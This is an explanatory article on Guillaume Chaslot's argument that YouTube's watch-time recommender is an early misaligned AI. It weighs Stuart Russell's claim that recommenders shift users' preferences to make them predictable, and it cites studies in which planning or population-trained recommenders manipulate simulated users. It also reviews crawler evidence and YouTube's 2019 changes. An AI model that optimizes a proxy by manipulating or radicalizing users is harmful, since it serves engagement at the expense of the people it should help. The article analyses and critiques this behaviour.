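# Guillaume Chaslot on engagement optimization as an early case of misaligned AI

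## What does Chaslot say went wrong with YouTube's recommendations?

Guillaume Chaslot is a French computer scientist who worked on YouTube's recommendations in 2010 and 2011 and later became one of their best-known critics. He argues that YouTube built an AI to maximize watch time, that watch time is a poor measure of what people want, and that maximizing it has spread sensational and false videos to large audiences. Others have since cited the case as an early example of an AI system optimized for the wrong goal.

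A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks the items each user sees. One fills YouTube's home page and "Up next" column, and others produce the feeds on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. According to Digital Journal's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), these algorithms select posts by predicting what a user will engage with. Engagement here means measurable activity, such as clicks, viewing time, replies and shares.

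A company can count the minutes a viewer spends on its site, but it cannot directly measure whether that time was worthwhile. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of the goal people care about. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a theoretical paper on how users with conflicting impulses can steer an algorithm, treats engagement as a common proxy and uses the example of video sites, which earn more advertising revenue when people watch longer. Misalignment is the gap between what an AI system pursues and what the people it should serve want or need. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (2022) describes a case in which some users came to a platform hoping to improve their mental health, but the system's objective was to keep them scrolling, and their mental health got worse.

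Imbue (2021), an AI company, summarized the model in researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell's paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI* when introducing a podcast interview with him. In that model, optimizing a proxy makes the user better off at first, then worse off as the system pushes the proxy too far. The proposed remedy is to let the user revise the proxy along the way. YouTube had already revised its own proxy once by the time Chaslot began to criticize it in public.

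### Chaslot's time at Google

Chaslot holds a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Maastricht University, according to O'Reilly's conference biography, *Guillaume Chaslot* (2018). He told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that he chose the board game Go as his subject because it was the most complex topic he could find. He then joined YouTube and began working on its recommendation algorithms in 2010. There he noticed that these algorithms promoted videos about a flat earth or the supposed dangers of vaccines.

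Chaslot proposed algorithms that would lead viewers out of their "filter bubbles", streams of videos that repeat the same view. His manager advised against the project, he went ahead anyway, and he says Google fired him shortly afterwards. *An enigmatic algorithm* (2019), a student project about YouTube, dates his recommendation work to 2010-11 and the firing to 2013. *The many faces fighting disinformation*, a profile by the Brussels organization EU DisinfoLab, says instead that he left because he could not get colleagues to recognize the problem. This discrepancy affects how much weight to give his account of the team's motives, but it has little bearing on the technical argument, which anyone can check without trusting him.

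Chaslot says he realized how serious the problem was only after he had left YouTube. *But there are so many of them*, a blog post that quotes a press report, describes a long bus ride he took through France in 2014. The man next to him was watching videos about a secret government plan to kill a quarter of the population, and each time one ended, YouTube played another that made much the same claim. Chaslot tried to explain that the recommendation engine was just showing the man more of what it predicted he would watch.

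In 2017 Chaslot began AlgoTransparency, a project that tracks YouTube's recommendations from outside the company and counts which videos are recommended most often. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017) reports his early finding that 70% of the videos recommended after one on climate change called climate change a hoax. Google rejects the project's methods.

### From views to watch time

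When Chaslot started, YouTube's system was maximizing video views. Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director who took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, said in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* that the team then put views above everything else and used machine learning to get more clicks. Clicks rose, but a viewer looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a spectacular punch and find a man in his living room talking about it. The viewer would then try another video, and another, and the system recorded each disappointed click as a success.

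On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor for suggested videos. Daily views immediately dropped by about 20%, while watch time rose. In a post to video makers that year, YouTube explained that the old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, and that more watching was a sign that viewers were happier with what they found. It also mentioned the extra revenue. YouTube then extended the change to search, and its announcement summed up the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching".

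So YouTube adopted watch time to fix the problems with clicks, and it was a proxy that worked better for both viewers and advertisers.

The dates also raise a question about his testimony. Lorica (2018), in *The importance of transparency and user control in machine learning*, quotes him as saying "our goal was to optimize watch time" when he worked on the algorithm. Yet his work on recommendations is usually dated as ending in 2011, and Goodrow says the target in early 2011 was views. Chaslot most likely worked on watch time while it was still an experiment, since Business Insider mentions rounds of data analysis and many meetings before the launch. He also remained at Google for about a year after the switch. Either way, he has inside knowledge of the period in which YouTube adopted watch time and of the attitudes of the people around him, but not of any version built after 2013. His claims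 about later versions rest on YouTube's publications and on watching the system from outside, as other researchers do.

### Ranking by expected minutes

The best public description of the mature watch-time system is *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, which three Google engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, published in 2016, after Chaslot had left. Their system used two neural networks. The first narrowed the millions of videos on the site to a few hundred candidates for a particular viewer. The second scored each candidate by its approximate expected watch time per impression (one display of a video to one viewer). The engineers trained the second network on records of videos that viewers had clicked or ignored, and weighted each click by how long the viewer then watched.

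Expected watch time is the chance that a viewer clicks on a video, multiplied by the average number of minutes watched by those who click. In an invented example, half the viewers who are shown a four-minute guide to repairing a washing machine click on it and watch all of it, so its expected watch time is 0.5 × 4 = 2 minutes. Only one in ten click on a conspiracy film, but they watch for 25 minutes, which gives 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 minutes. The film ranks higher, although five times as many people clicked on the guide and it solved their problem. Real click rates are much lower, but dividing both rates by ten would not change the order.

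By the same arithmetic, a 25-minute cooking lesson with the same figures would also beat the repair guide. To explain why the algorithm would favor conspiracy theories in particular, Chaslot needs a further premise, that extreme material is unusually good at holding attention. Google disputes this. TNW's *'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019) reports that a company spokesperson cited internal studies in which people engaged more with quality content. Chaslot preferred to believe Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had said that content close to the limit of what a platform allows draws more engagement.

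Chaslot argues that a video persuading its viewer that the media are lying can increase time spent on YouTube, because that viewer has less reason to turn on the television or open a newspaper. "For the algorithm it's a super-cool win," he told KQED. This mechanism requires the system to count viewing that follows the video, and YouTube said in its 2012 post that suggestions took account of successive views and that it was optimizing for a longer viewing session overall. Suppose one ten-minute news report leads on average to five more minutes on the site, while another of the same length, which tells viewers to distrust all other news, leads to fifteen more. A system that maximizes session length would credit the first with 15 minutes and the second with 25. This can happen without any engineer favoring distrust or the software having any concept of it.

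Chaslot objects to the defense that an algorithm only reflects its users. He told Lorica that when the system did something strange, the team blamed the users. If it showed violent videos, the team reasoned that people must be violent. He accepts the comparison with a mirror but says the algorithm is "not a flat mirror", because it enlarges some parts of life and shrinks others.

### The feedback loop and its heaviest users

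So far the viewers' tastes and the stock of videos have stayed fixed. Chaslot's larger worry is that recommendations change both. In a Twitter thread in 2019 he set out a cycle with four steps:

1. People who spend a great deal of time on YouTube have more influence on its recommendations.
2. The videos they watch therefore get more views.
3. Video makers notice and produce more of the same.
4. People spend even more time on that material, which returns the cycle to its start.

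The first step depends on what he calls hyper-engaged users. Suppose that out of 100 viewers, 95 watch for 10 minutes a day and 5 watch for 200. The 95 watch 950 minutes in total, and the 5 watch 1,000. A system that learns from watch time therefore gets slightly more than half of its data from those 5 viewers. If they spend that time on flat-earth videos, those videos look like the most successful on the site.

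Chaslot gives the example of an acquaintance he calls Brian, who withdrew from society as he became absorbed in YouTube's conspiracy videos. The technology news site HEXUS reports his argument that a viewer like Brian is a "jackpot" for the AI, which then tries to reproduce his viewing pattern in others.

In their 2016 engineering paper, Covington and his co-authors reported that they drew a fixed number of training examples from each user for the network that picks the candidates, because otherwise a small group of very active users would dominate the training. So Google's engineers had seen the same problem and corrected for it in one of the system's two stages. That supports Chaslot's view that the effect is real, but it weakens any claim that heavy users still influenced the system in full proportion to their viewing by 2016. The correction gives each user equal weight in that network's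 training, but it doesn't stop video makers from chasing total minutes, half of which still come from the five heavy users.

There is good evidence for the third step from YouTube's side. After the 2012 switch, Goodrow took calls from people whose income had collapsed, including one who had quit his job to make misleading videos. Video makers adapted quickly. In the same year, YouTube had to warn them against cutting videos short to raise the share that viewers finished, or padding them to collect more minutes. Chaslot added in a late 2019 talk that flat-earth and anti-vaccine communities do well partly because their members are so active and put so much effort into their videos, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020). TNW reports that his advice to anyone who wanted to succeed under these rules was "to surf the policy line", meaning to be as outrageous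 as the platform permits.

Chaslot's years at Google give the least support to the fourth step. It is plausible that viewers spend more time on a kind of video as the supply grows, but showing that recommendations caused the increase requires comparing what viewers watched with what they would have watched without the recommendations.

### A car that likes traffic jams

In the 2019 talk, Chaslot advised people who manage advanced AI systems to look at the metric a system is optimizing and then imagine what would happen if the system had unlimited data. This tests the metric by assuming the system becomes very good at optimizing it.

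Chaslot gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money by showing advertisements to its passenger. Longer trips mean more advertisements, so software that maximizes advertising revenue would favor long routes and traffic jams. Better maps and traffic forecasts would make this worse by helping the car find jams. Software designed to reach the destination quickly and safely would use the same maps and forecasts to the passenger's benefit.

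In Chaslot's comparison, the fault lies entirely in what the car's owner has told it to maximize, which follows from how the owner makes money. The car's sensors and planning work properly. The comparison makes his argument look stronger than it is, because everyone in a car has a destination and anyone can see that a detour is a loss. Many people open YouTube just to pass the time, and a longer stay may be exactly what they want. Goodrow's ideal service was a television that, whenever you turn it on, is showing the program you would be most likely to watch. Choosing programs this way requires predicting what you will watch, but not whether you will be glad you watched it. Calling the extra minutes a detour therefore requires evidence of what viewers want beyond the fact that they keep watching, and most of Chaslot's remedies are ways of getting that evidence.

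### What he would change

Chaslot's first remedy is a loss function aligned with what users want. Engineers train a machine-learning system to minimize its loss function, a formula that scores how far the system's output falls short of the goal. He suggested to Lorica that YouTube could maximize likes and dislikes, or ask viewers whether they had enjoyed a video and whether it was helping them in their lives. He thought extreme content would do less well under such measures, and he complained that YouTube did not even try them.

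YouTube disputes that last point. In 2018 a spokesperson told KQED that the algorithm had changed since Chaslot left and now focused on viewer satisfaction, using signals such as likes, dislikes and shares. YouTube later described a measure called "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts only videos rated four or five, and uses a model trained on those ratings to predict how other viewers would have rated what they watched. Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director quoted by PPC Land, says that the weights given to signals now also differ between people and devices. Time spent might count for more on a television, for example, and a like for more on a phone. AlgoTransparency's description of the system's real objective on its website, "The algorithm maximizes watch time", is therefore fair for 2012 but too simple for later versions. Outsiders can't easily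 judge how far it oversimplifies. In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) objected that YouTube had never fully explained the other factors or their relative importance.

Asking viewers whether they are satisfied can identify a video that wasted their time, but not one that successfully misled them. Suppose the system scores the two invented videos by multiplying expected minutes by the share of viewers who would give four or five stars. If 90% of the guide's viewers and 40% of the film's would do so, the guide scores 1.8 and the film 1.0, so the guide now ranks first, as Chaslot hoped. But the film's ratings come only from the one person in ten who chose to click on it. If those viewers already believe its claims and 90% of them give it four or five stars, the film scores 2.25 and stays on top.

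That may be why his criticism goes beyond the metric. In a talk summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he criticized YouTube for using one algorithm to enforce its content policy and another to raise engagement, which lets determined groups exploit one against the other. He would have a single system optimize for both, using richer signals that include the kinds of comments a video attracts and the reasons people give for reporting it. Collecting such signals means interrupting viewers with questions, which a company that depends on engagement has little reason to do.

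He also told TNW (*Algorithm researcher says 'lying on YouTube is still a profitable business'*, 2020) that recommendation algorithms can "zoom out" and help people discover new things, rather than "zoom in" on one topic. He says he built some of these at Google and found it fairly easy, but they were less efficient at producing watch time.

Chaslot nearly always brings up transparency. He argues that people on Facebook or Twitter notice when a friend posts something disturbing, but nobody sees what YouTube shows to other people. He wants the company to publish which videos it recommends and how often. He told EU DisinfoLab that checking facts one at a time cannot keep up if the algorithm determines 70% of the views.

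Chaslot calls for legal responsibility as well as publication. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Chaslot calls its application to recommendations a loophole because, he says, recommendations did not exist when Congress passed it. That is not quite right, since researchers had working recommender systems by 1994, but his point still holds that promoting a video a billion times is different from hosting it. He would treat whoever does the promoting as a publisher.

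Finally, Chaslot wants users to have control. His short-term advice in 2019 was to delete the recommendations or limit them to channels the viewer has subscribed to. He used a browser extension that hid them, because he too clicked on stupid things when he saw them. For the long term, he told TNW that "we need people to be in control of the AI".

YouTube has since moved partway in this direction. Yildirim (2026), in *YouTube Will Now Let You Customize Your Algorithm Using AI*, reports that the company announced custom feeds in September 2026. Viewers describe in ordinary language what they want a feed to contain, such as long documentaries for winding down in the evening, and can edit the description later or switch back to the regular feed. This gives them a say over subject and mood, which is far more control than they had when Chaslot complained and they could do little more than block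 a channel. But his argument calls for a different kind of control, in which viewers choose what the ranking maximizes within a subject.

Chaslot objects to the metric and the business model behind it, but he is hopeful about AI in general. He said in 2019 that a well-tuned recommender that helped people get what they want "would be amazing", and a year later he predicted that AIs would help people achieve their full potential. He seems to have said little in public about AI since. The latest statement of his views appears to be the EU DisinfoLab profile, which covers disinformation and access to platforms' data. The profile is undated but mentions his appearance in the 2020 film *The Social Dilemma*.

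Chaslot does not appear to have used the phrase "misaligned AI" himself. The closest phrase is "incentive misalignment", which is the summarizer's wording in the Montreal summary. The label comes from others, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who tweeted that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs", according to the newsletter jasmi.news.

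## How do Stuart Russell and the Center for Humane Technology use the same example?

The best-known academic version of the comparison comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control, he uses social media to show that even a simple system can do great harm if people give it the wrong objective. A few months later, Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) described YouTube's pursuit of viewing time as the most alarming case of misaligned AI.

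Russell goes further than Chaslot and argues that the software does best by changing the viewers. Chaslot's feedback loop only requires the software to select and amplify material that holds attention, so it can run even if no viewer's tastes change.

### Why predictable users earn more clicks

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) quotes the key passage from Russell. It begins with an algorithm that maximizes the probability that a user clicks on an item. The obvious method is to show people what they already like. Russell says the better method is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", since the system then wastes fewer recommendations. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the changes push people toward extremes. He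 lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of NATO among the consequences.

A preference shift is a change in what a user likes or believes that is caused by what the system shows. An invented example shows how causing one could increase clicks. Suppose a system makes ten recommendations to one user. If it shows varied items, each gets 0.5 clicks on average, for a total of 5. If it instead starts with three items that get only 0.3 clicks each but give the user a strong taste for one kind of material, the other seven get 0.9 each, and the total is (3 × 0.3) + (7 × 0.9) = 7.2.

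The result depends on how far ahead the system plans. After four recommendations, the varied items have earned more clicks, 2.0 to 1.8, and the second course overtakes them only at the fifth. A system that plans only one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.3, picks the varied item every time, and never reaches the items that earn 0.9.

YouTube's 2016 system scored each display of a video separately, so Russell's argument doesn't apply to it directly. His argument better fits reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to collect the largest total reward over many steps. Even then, the software would have to try the weaker items on enough users to discover that clicks rose later.

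### Changing users without a plan

A one-step system may still exploit preference shifts, depending on how its developers train it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. If one copy happens to push its users toward predictable tastes, its predictions improve, so the procedure duplicates it. Each copy learns only from immediate results, but competition favors copies whose past choices made their present task easier.

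The researchers first tested this in a very simple game. A learner that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point at the next step, so a learner trained only for immediate reward should never cooperate. Ordinary learners almost never did, but those trained with population-based training in large populations often did. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, also kept cooperating in three of five runs without any competition between copies, because it attributed the reward from its previous move to its current one.

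Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news service in which showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic. When 20 learners competed, predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further than under ordinary training. This extra drift appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. Moving the learners between separate groups of readers, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple game but failed in the news service.

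The extra drift in these experiments therefore depends on choosing between rival versions by their results, and retraining on new data alone doesn't produce it. Companies do something similar when they run several versions of a feed for weeks and keep the most engaging one. But the researchers built the toy readers to be easy to influence, so the experiments don't show how easily real readers change.

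### An experiment on simulated users

Russell later helped test his own argument. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposed a way to detect preference shifts before a company releases a recommender. The researchers used simulated users because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences.

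Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users usually chose items close to their taste, with some randomness, and their tastes then drifted toward those the users expected to be easy to satisfy. The researchers made choices least random around 270 degrees, so a recommender that moved users' tastes there could get more engagement.

They compared a recommender that looked one step ahead with one that used reinforcement learning to plan. They also trained a planning recommender with a penalty. Its objective gave equal weight to engagement, how well the chosen items suited users' initial tastes, and how well they suited the tastes users would have developed if the system had shown them items at random. The paper calls these last tastes "natural".

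| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31%, but the items it led users to choose were worth nothing when judged by those users' original preferences. The one-step recommender moved people in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalty reversed most of the damage, but engagement was 30% lower than under unrestricted planning. The paper describes this loss as slight, though few companies would agree. Engagement was also about 8% lower than under the one-step recommender, a fairer comparison for a company that has never used planning.

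A real company would see only what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 such records, each ten steps long, to infer the tastes that would explain the choices. They then used it to predict how tastes would change under a recommender that had not been deployed. Its estimates were almost as good as those made with full knowledge of the simulation's rules. A recommender trained on this learned model with the penalty still did far better on the three measures combined than one trained without it, scoring 15.52 to 3.36.

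The method treats any large departure from a person's initial or natural tastes as suspect. Someone who discovers chess through a recommendation and comes to love it would count against the system. The researchers accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

They also say that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that nobody had yet measured how much recommender systems undesirably influence preferences in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research center, left out this caution when it reported that the study revealed that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" users. The study shows that a planning system can do what Russell described if users' preferences can be changed in the right way. It has no data on whether Facebook's or YouTube's systems did so, although Russell had written in 2019 as though the effect were already happening.

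### Asking for real-world evidence

zdgroff had raised this objection a year earlier. The post accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, zdgroff argued, so any gain would probably disappear in the noise, or be tiny next to the gain from simply showing people what they already wanted.

The strongest reply came from a commenter called reallyeli, who offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and they become more radical. In the ten-recommendation example, the two explanations predict different choices only because the taste-shifting items start at 0.3. If they started at 0.6, a one-step system would choose them for their immediate clicks and change the user as a side effect. Reallyeli proposed a test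 in which an algorithm chooses between an item that many people would click on and one that fewer would click on but that would polarize those who did. Only a system that benefits from polarization would choose the second.

Another commenter, Sam Clarke, objected to asking whether an algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally". He thought the question should be whether changing users is a good strategy for scoring well in training. Reallyeli agreed to drop the word but still asked whether the effect on users' preferences helps to explain why training produced this model rather than another. That wording seems right because it doesn't require any claim about the software's intentions.

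The best factual evidence in zdgroff's thread was that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications. This shows that a major platform had tried a method capable of planning, but not that it changed anyone's tastes. Ozzie Gooen pointed to stories of relatives transformed by cable news and argued that a system that steers people to such sources must change them too. zdgroff answered that most of this was anecdote, and that a news channel might give people new information, true or false, without changing what they want.

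zdgroff also suggested an experiment: expose one group to a recommender and keep another away from it, then put both in the same setting and see whether the first group has become more predictable. A positive result would establish Russell's effect on users. It would leave open whether the system had learned to produce that effect because it paid.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of X, formerly Twitter, which found that as the algorithm gets better at reading people's behavior, its feed moves further from what they care about. This supports the complaint that engagement is a poor proxy for what people care about. It gives less support to Russell's claim that feeds reshape people's interests, because if a feed had done so, one would expect the feed and those interests to move closer together.

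Russell kept the argument in a later, undated interview with the Foresight Institute, which getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI* summarizes. He begins with clickbait, headlines that people tap on and then dislike, which is similar to YouTube's old problem with misleading thumbnails. He then describes how a steady supply of slightly more extreme content moves people over weeks and months toward positions that make them highly predictable. He also appeals to a mathematical result, that optimizing hard for an incomplete objective pushes whatever it leaves out to extreme values. This result explains why a designer should worry about leaving users' beliefs out of the objective, but only measurement can show how much a given feed changes those beliefs.

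### The Center for Humane Technology's version

Tristan Harris founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of social media, after working as a design ethicist at Google. Chaslot was the guest on *Down the Rabbit Hole by Design* (2019), an episode of the center's podcast. The episode's description closely follows his account of YouTube but blames advertising for making watch time YouTube's top priority, whatever the content.

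The 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* took this argument to a far larger audience. Harris is its central figure, and Chaslot also appears. Wiblin and Keiran Harris, the podcast's producer, report in *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020) that 38 million households watched the film in its first 28 days. In terms very close to Russell's, they describe its claim that the algorithms try to shift what people believe and enjoy to make it easier to predict what will keep them on the site.

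Harris conflates making people more predictable with predicting them more accurately. He says that machines profit by making people more predictable, but he illustrates this with a "voodoo doll", his term for a model of each user that grows more accurate with every click the company records. A company can improve such a model without changing the user. Harris also says that people online are falling into simpler habits and simpler language, which would be the kind of change Russell describes, but he gives no measurements of it.

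Harris's strongest evidence concerns selection. He cites internal Facebook research, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020, as finding that 64% of joins to extremist groups came from the company's own recommendations. After his colleague Renée DiResta joined a group about homemade baby food, Facebook suggested anti-vaccine groups. Once someone joined those, he says, the suggestions moved on to conspiracy theories such as QAnon. People's beliefs may well have changed after they joined, but Facebook did not need to change them to gain from recommending the groups.

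In *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 talk, Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin presented social media as humanity's first contact with AI and the new generative systems as its second. In their account, social media feeds are a warning about what happens when companies release AI in a race for users. In an April 2026 interview, summarized in Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, Harris was still connecting the incentives of social media companies with those of AI companies.

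### Rob Wiblin's objections

Rob Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major world problems. He sympathized with the film's conclusions but found its arguments incomplete, and he raised several objections with Harris.

One question was how concerns about social media differ from past moral panics, such as fears that bicycles and arcade games would corrupt the young. Harris replied that some of the old fears were accurate, and that social media reaches three billion people, so small design choices have large effects. He also said that most technology executives he knows keep their own children off it. That may reflect the executives' beliefs, but it is weak evidence of the products' effects.

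Wiblin then asked what social media should be compared with. Friends and colleagues already tend to share one another's politics, tabloids have sold sensational stories for centuries, and television uses cliffhangers to keep viewers through the advertisements. Harris answered that text makes it easier to fake credibility, since a stranger ranting in pajamas on a video call would persuade fewer people than the same claims on a site that looks like a local newspaper. This is a reasonable point about text, but it doesn't answer Wiblin's question about how much worse social media has made things, because a fake newspaper can mislead people without any recommendation algorithm.

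Wiblin, an economist by training, also asked how a product could be bad for people who choose to use it. Harris denied that attention is a choice. He said that drivers on a freeway all turn to look at a crash, and a social network would conclude that everyone wants crashes. Chaslot's objection to watch time is essentially the same. This is one of Harris's better replies because it identifies a measurement error without assuming that anyone's preferences have changed.

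Wiblin suggested that the internet itself could be responsible, since people with odd beliefs would find each other on websites even without Facebook. Harris replied that attracting an audience to a new website takes work, whereas Facebook recommends groups automatically. He added that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had admitted in a paper that YouTube has a self-reinforcing effect. That last point was overstated, because Carroll and colleagues list the paper among studies that simulate users with rules the researchers wrote by hand, and such a study can't settle what happened on YouTube.

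Harris acknowledged in his interview with Wiblin that the systems keep changing. Chaslot had said that YouTube recommended flat-earth videos to people who searched for the moon landing, but it no longer did. Harris credited years of criticism and asked why YouTube would have acted if there had been no problem. But companies also respond to bad publicity, so the change doesn't show how large the effect had been. Harris prefers to "zoom out" from any one month's details and look at the incentives, which makes his view hard to refute with a study of any particular version of the system.

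He was more specific about remedies. He said Congress could require large platforms to replace targeted advertising with subscriptions, with a subsidized basic service for those who can't pay, and engineers could refuse to join companies that won't change. He doubted a better metric would be enough, because after Facebook replaced raw engagement with a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", political parties in Europe found that their polarizing posts did better.

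### Three versions compared

| | Chaslot | Russell | Center for Humane Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system optimizes | Watch time | Clicks, minutes or advertising revenue | Attention, for sale to advertisers |
| How harm arises | The system amplifies extreme material and its heaviest viewers | The system makes people's tastes more predictable | Personal feeds exploit human weaknesses and erode a shared reality |
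| Who is at fault | The company that chose the metric and hides the results | Designers who set an incomplete objective, under pressure from revenue | Companies that live on advertising |
| What to do | Better metrics, published data, legal responsibility and user control | More visibility, and systems built around what users care about | Subscriptions, regulation and pressure from employees |

Russell is the least critical of individuals. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of his views, he gives researchers the benefit of the doubt about their intentions and says that those who know about the effect may lack the power to change a profitable algorithm.

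The three accounts also lead to different conclusions about subscriptions. A flat fee would remove the direct reward for keeping users watching longer, which is the Center's main complaint and much of Chaslot's. But a company that trained its system to maximize renewals could still gain by making subscribers easier to please, so the problem Russell describes would remain.

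## Does the evidence support him?

Chaslot makes two claims that need different evidence. He says that YouTube's system pushes people toward extreme or false videos, and that maximizing engagement gives people something other than what they value. Either could be true without the other, because a system might lead viewers to conspiracy films they are glad to have found, or to harmless videos they later regret watching. Researchers have tested the push toward extremes mainly on YouTube, while the best studies of engagement and values concern X.

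### What the crawler found

Chaslot wrote his first program for tracking recommendations in 2016. *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, by Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues, describes how it works. The program runs a search on YouTube, takes the first few results and collects the top recommendations beside each. It repeats this for the recommended videos, down to a fixed depth, and then ranks the videos by how often they appear. With five search results, five recommendations per video and five levels, one search yields 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 videos, counting repeats.

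Responsible Intelligent Systems reports Chaslot's early results. When his program searched for whether the earth was flat or round, 90% of the recommended videos said it was flat. On climate change, 70% of the recommendations called it a hoax, while Chaslot found that only 25% of the first 20 results on Google's search engine denied global warming. The Markup (2022) quotes his finding from the eve of the 2016 US presidential election that more than 80% of recommended videos favored Donald Trump, whether the search was for "Trump" or "Clinton".

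These figures describe what YouTube offered an anonymous visitor who searched for a particular question. Chaslot chose the questions himself, as MIT Technology Review (2018) pointed out, and people who search for whether the earth is flat are not typical viewers. Few people make videos arguing that it is round, so flat-earth videos may have outnumbered them before any algorithm ranked them. The program also had no viewing history, whereas YouTube tailors its recommendations to each logged-in user. And it followed every recommendation it collected, while real viewers ignore most of them. It therefore can't show how many people saw these videos, or what they would have watched without the recommendations.

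Alfano and colleagues used a modified version of the program in August and September 2019 with more ordinary starting points. They ran 30 searches on six topics, and three people rated the 100 most recommended videos for each topic. For "gurus" such as Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro, 47.5% of the videos still available contained conspiracy claims. The figure was 11.5% for natural foods and 3% for tiny houses. The raters counted any claim that powerful forces try to influence the subject of the video as a conspiracy claim, which includes some mild and possibly true claims. Alfano and colleagues also had no neutral baseline, so they could not say whether another recommender system would have promoted fewer such videos. They showed that recommendations could lead from everyday interests to conspiracy theories, but not how many people followed them there.

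### The dispute over the RT video

In April 2019 the US government released special counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. A week later, Chaslot announced that YouTube had recommended one analysis of the report from more channels than any other, and that it came from RT, which the Russian government funds. Daring Fireball's *YouTube Gamed Into Recommending Russian Propaganda on Mueller Report* (2019) quotes his figures of more than 500,000 recommendations from 236 of the roughly 1,000 channels he monitored daily. Quartz's *Did YouTube help China's anti-Hong Kong propaganda go viral* puts the number of recommendations at more than 400,000.

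YouTube replied that it could not reproduce the results and that AlgoTransparency did not reflect how its recommendations work or how people watch. The company told TNW that it bases recommendations on surveys, likes, dislikes and shares.

The finding was narrower than the headlines suggested. Chaslot told TNW that other videos about the report received more recommendations in total. The RT video stood out because so many channels led to it for two days. The recommendations then stopped, and he said nobody really understood why. According to EU vs Disinfo, the video had just over 64,000 views at the time, a small audience on a site where people watch more than a billion hours a day.

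Chaslot replied that if his results were wrong, he would like to know where, and he again called for YouTube to publish its recommendations. He also said that a Google engineer, in a talk about correcting biases in YouTube, had used a video that AlgoTransparency had already flagged as an example. That single match is modest support for his results. YouTube's objection about how people watch is fair, because his program had no viewing history, but outsiders can't assess the company's failed attempt to reproduce his results while it keeps the records.

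### What changed in 2019

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were flat-earth videos, phony miracle cures and false claims about the September 11 attacks. Human evaluators' judgments of videos would train the recommendation software. The change would affect less than 1% of the content on the site and begin in the United States. The videos would stay online, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

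Chaslot tweeted that the decision was "a great victory which will save thousands", as James Hale (2019) reported in Tubefilter, a video-industry news site.

That June, YouTube reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations had fallen by more than half. In December, *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put the drop at 70%, counting only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. It also said that for news, science and history, the quality of information matters "much more than engagement". So YouTube accepted a good part of Chaslot's case on those subjects.

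Faddoul and colleagues, including Chaslot, checked the company's figures from outside. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their program took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 recommendations a logged-out visitor would see. Software then estimated from each video's title, description, transcript and comments how likely it was to promote a conspiracy theory. When the researchers compared the software's results with human judgments, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos.

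Across more than 8 million recommendations, the conspiratorial share peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% around the start of June 2019. When the researchers gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share peaked at about 6%, fell until May 2019 and then rose again, ending only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

The cut was also uneven. Ten channels' share of the conspiratorial recommendations fell from more than 20% to less than 0.5%, while the share from five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. The program found no conspiratorial recommendations about the coronavirus, although YouTube hosted many such videos. Faddoul and colleagues concluded that YouTube had the technology to demote conspiracy theories and was choosing which ones to demote.

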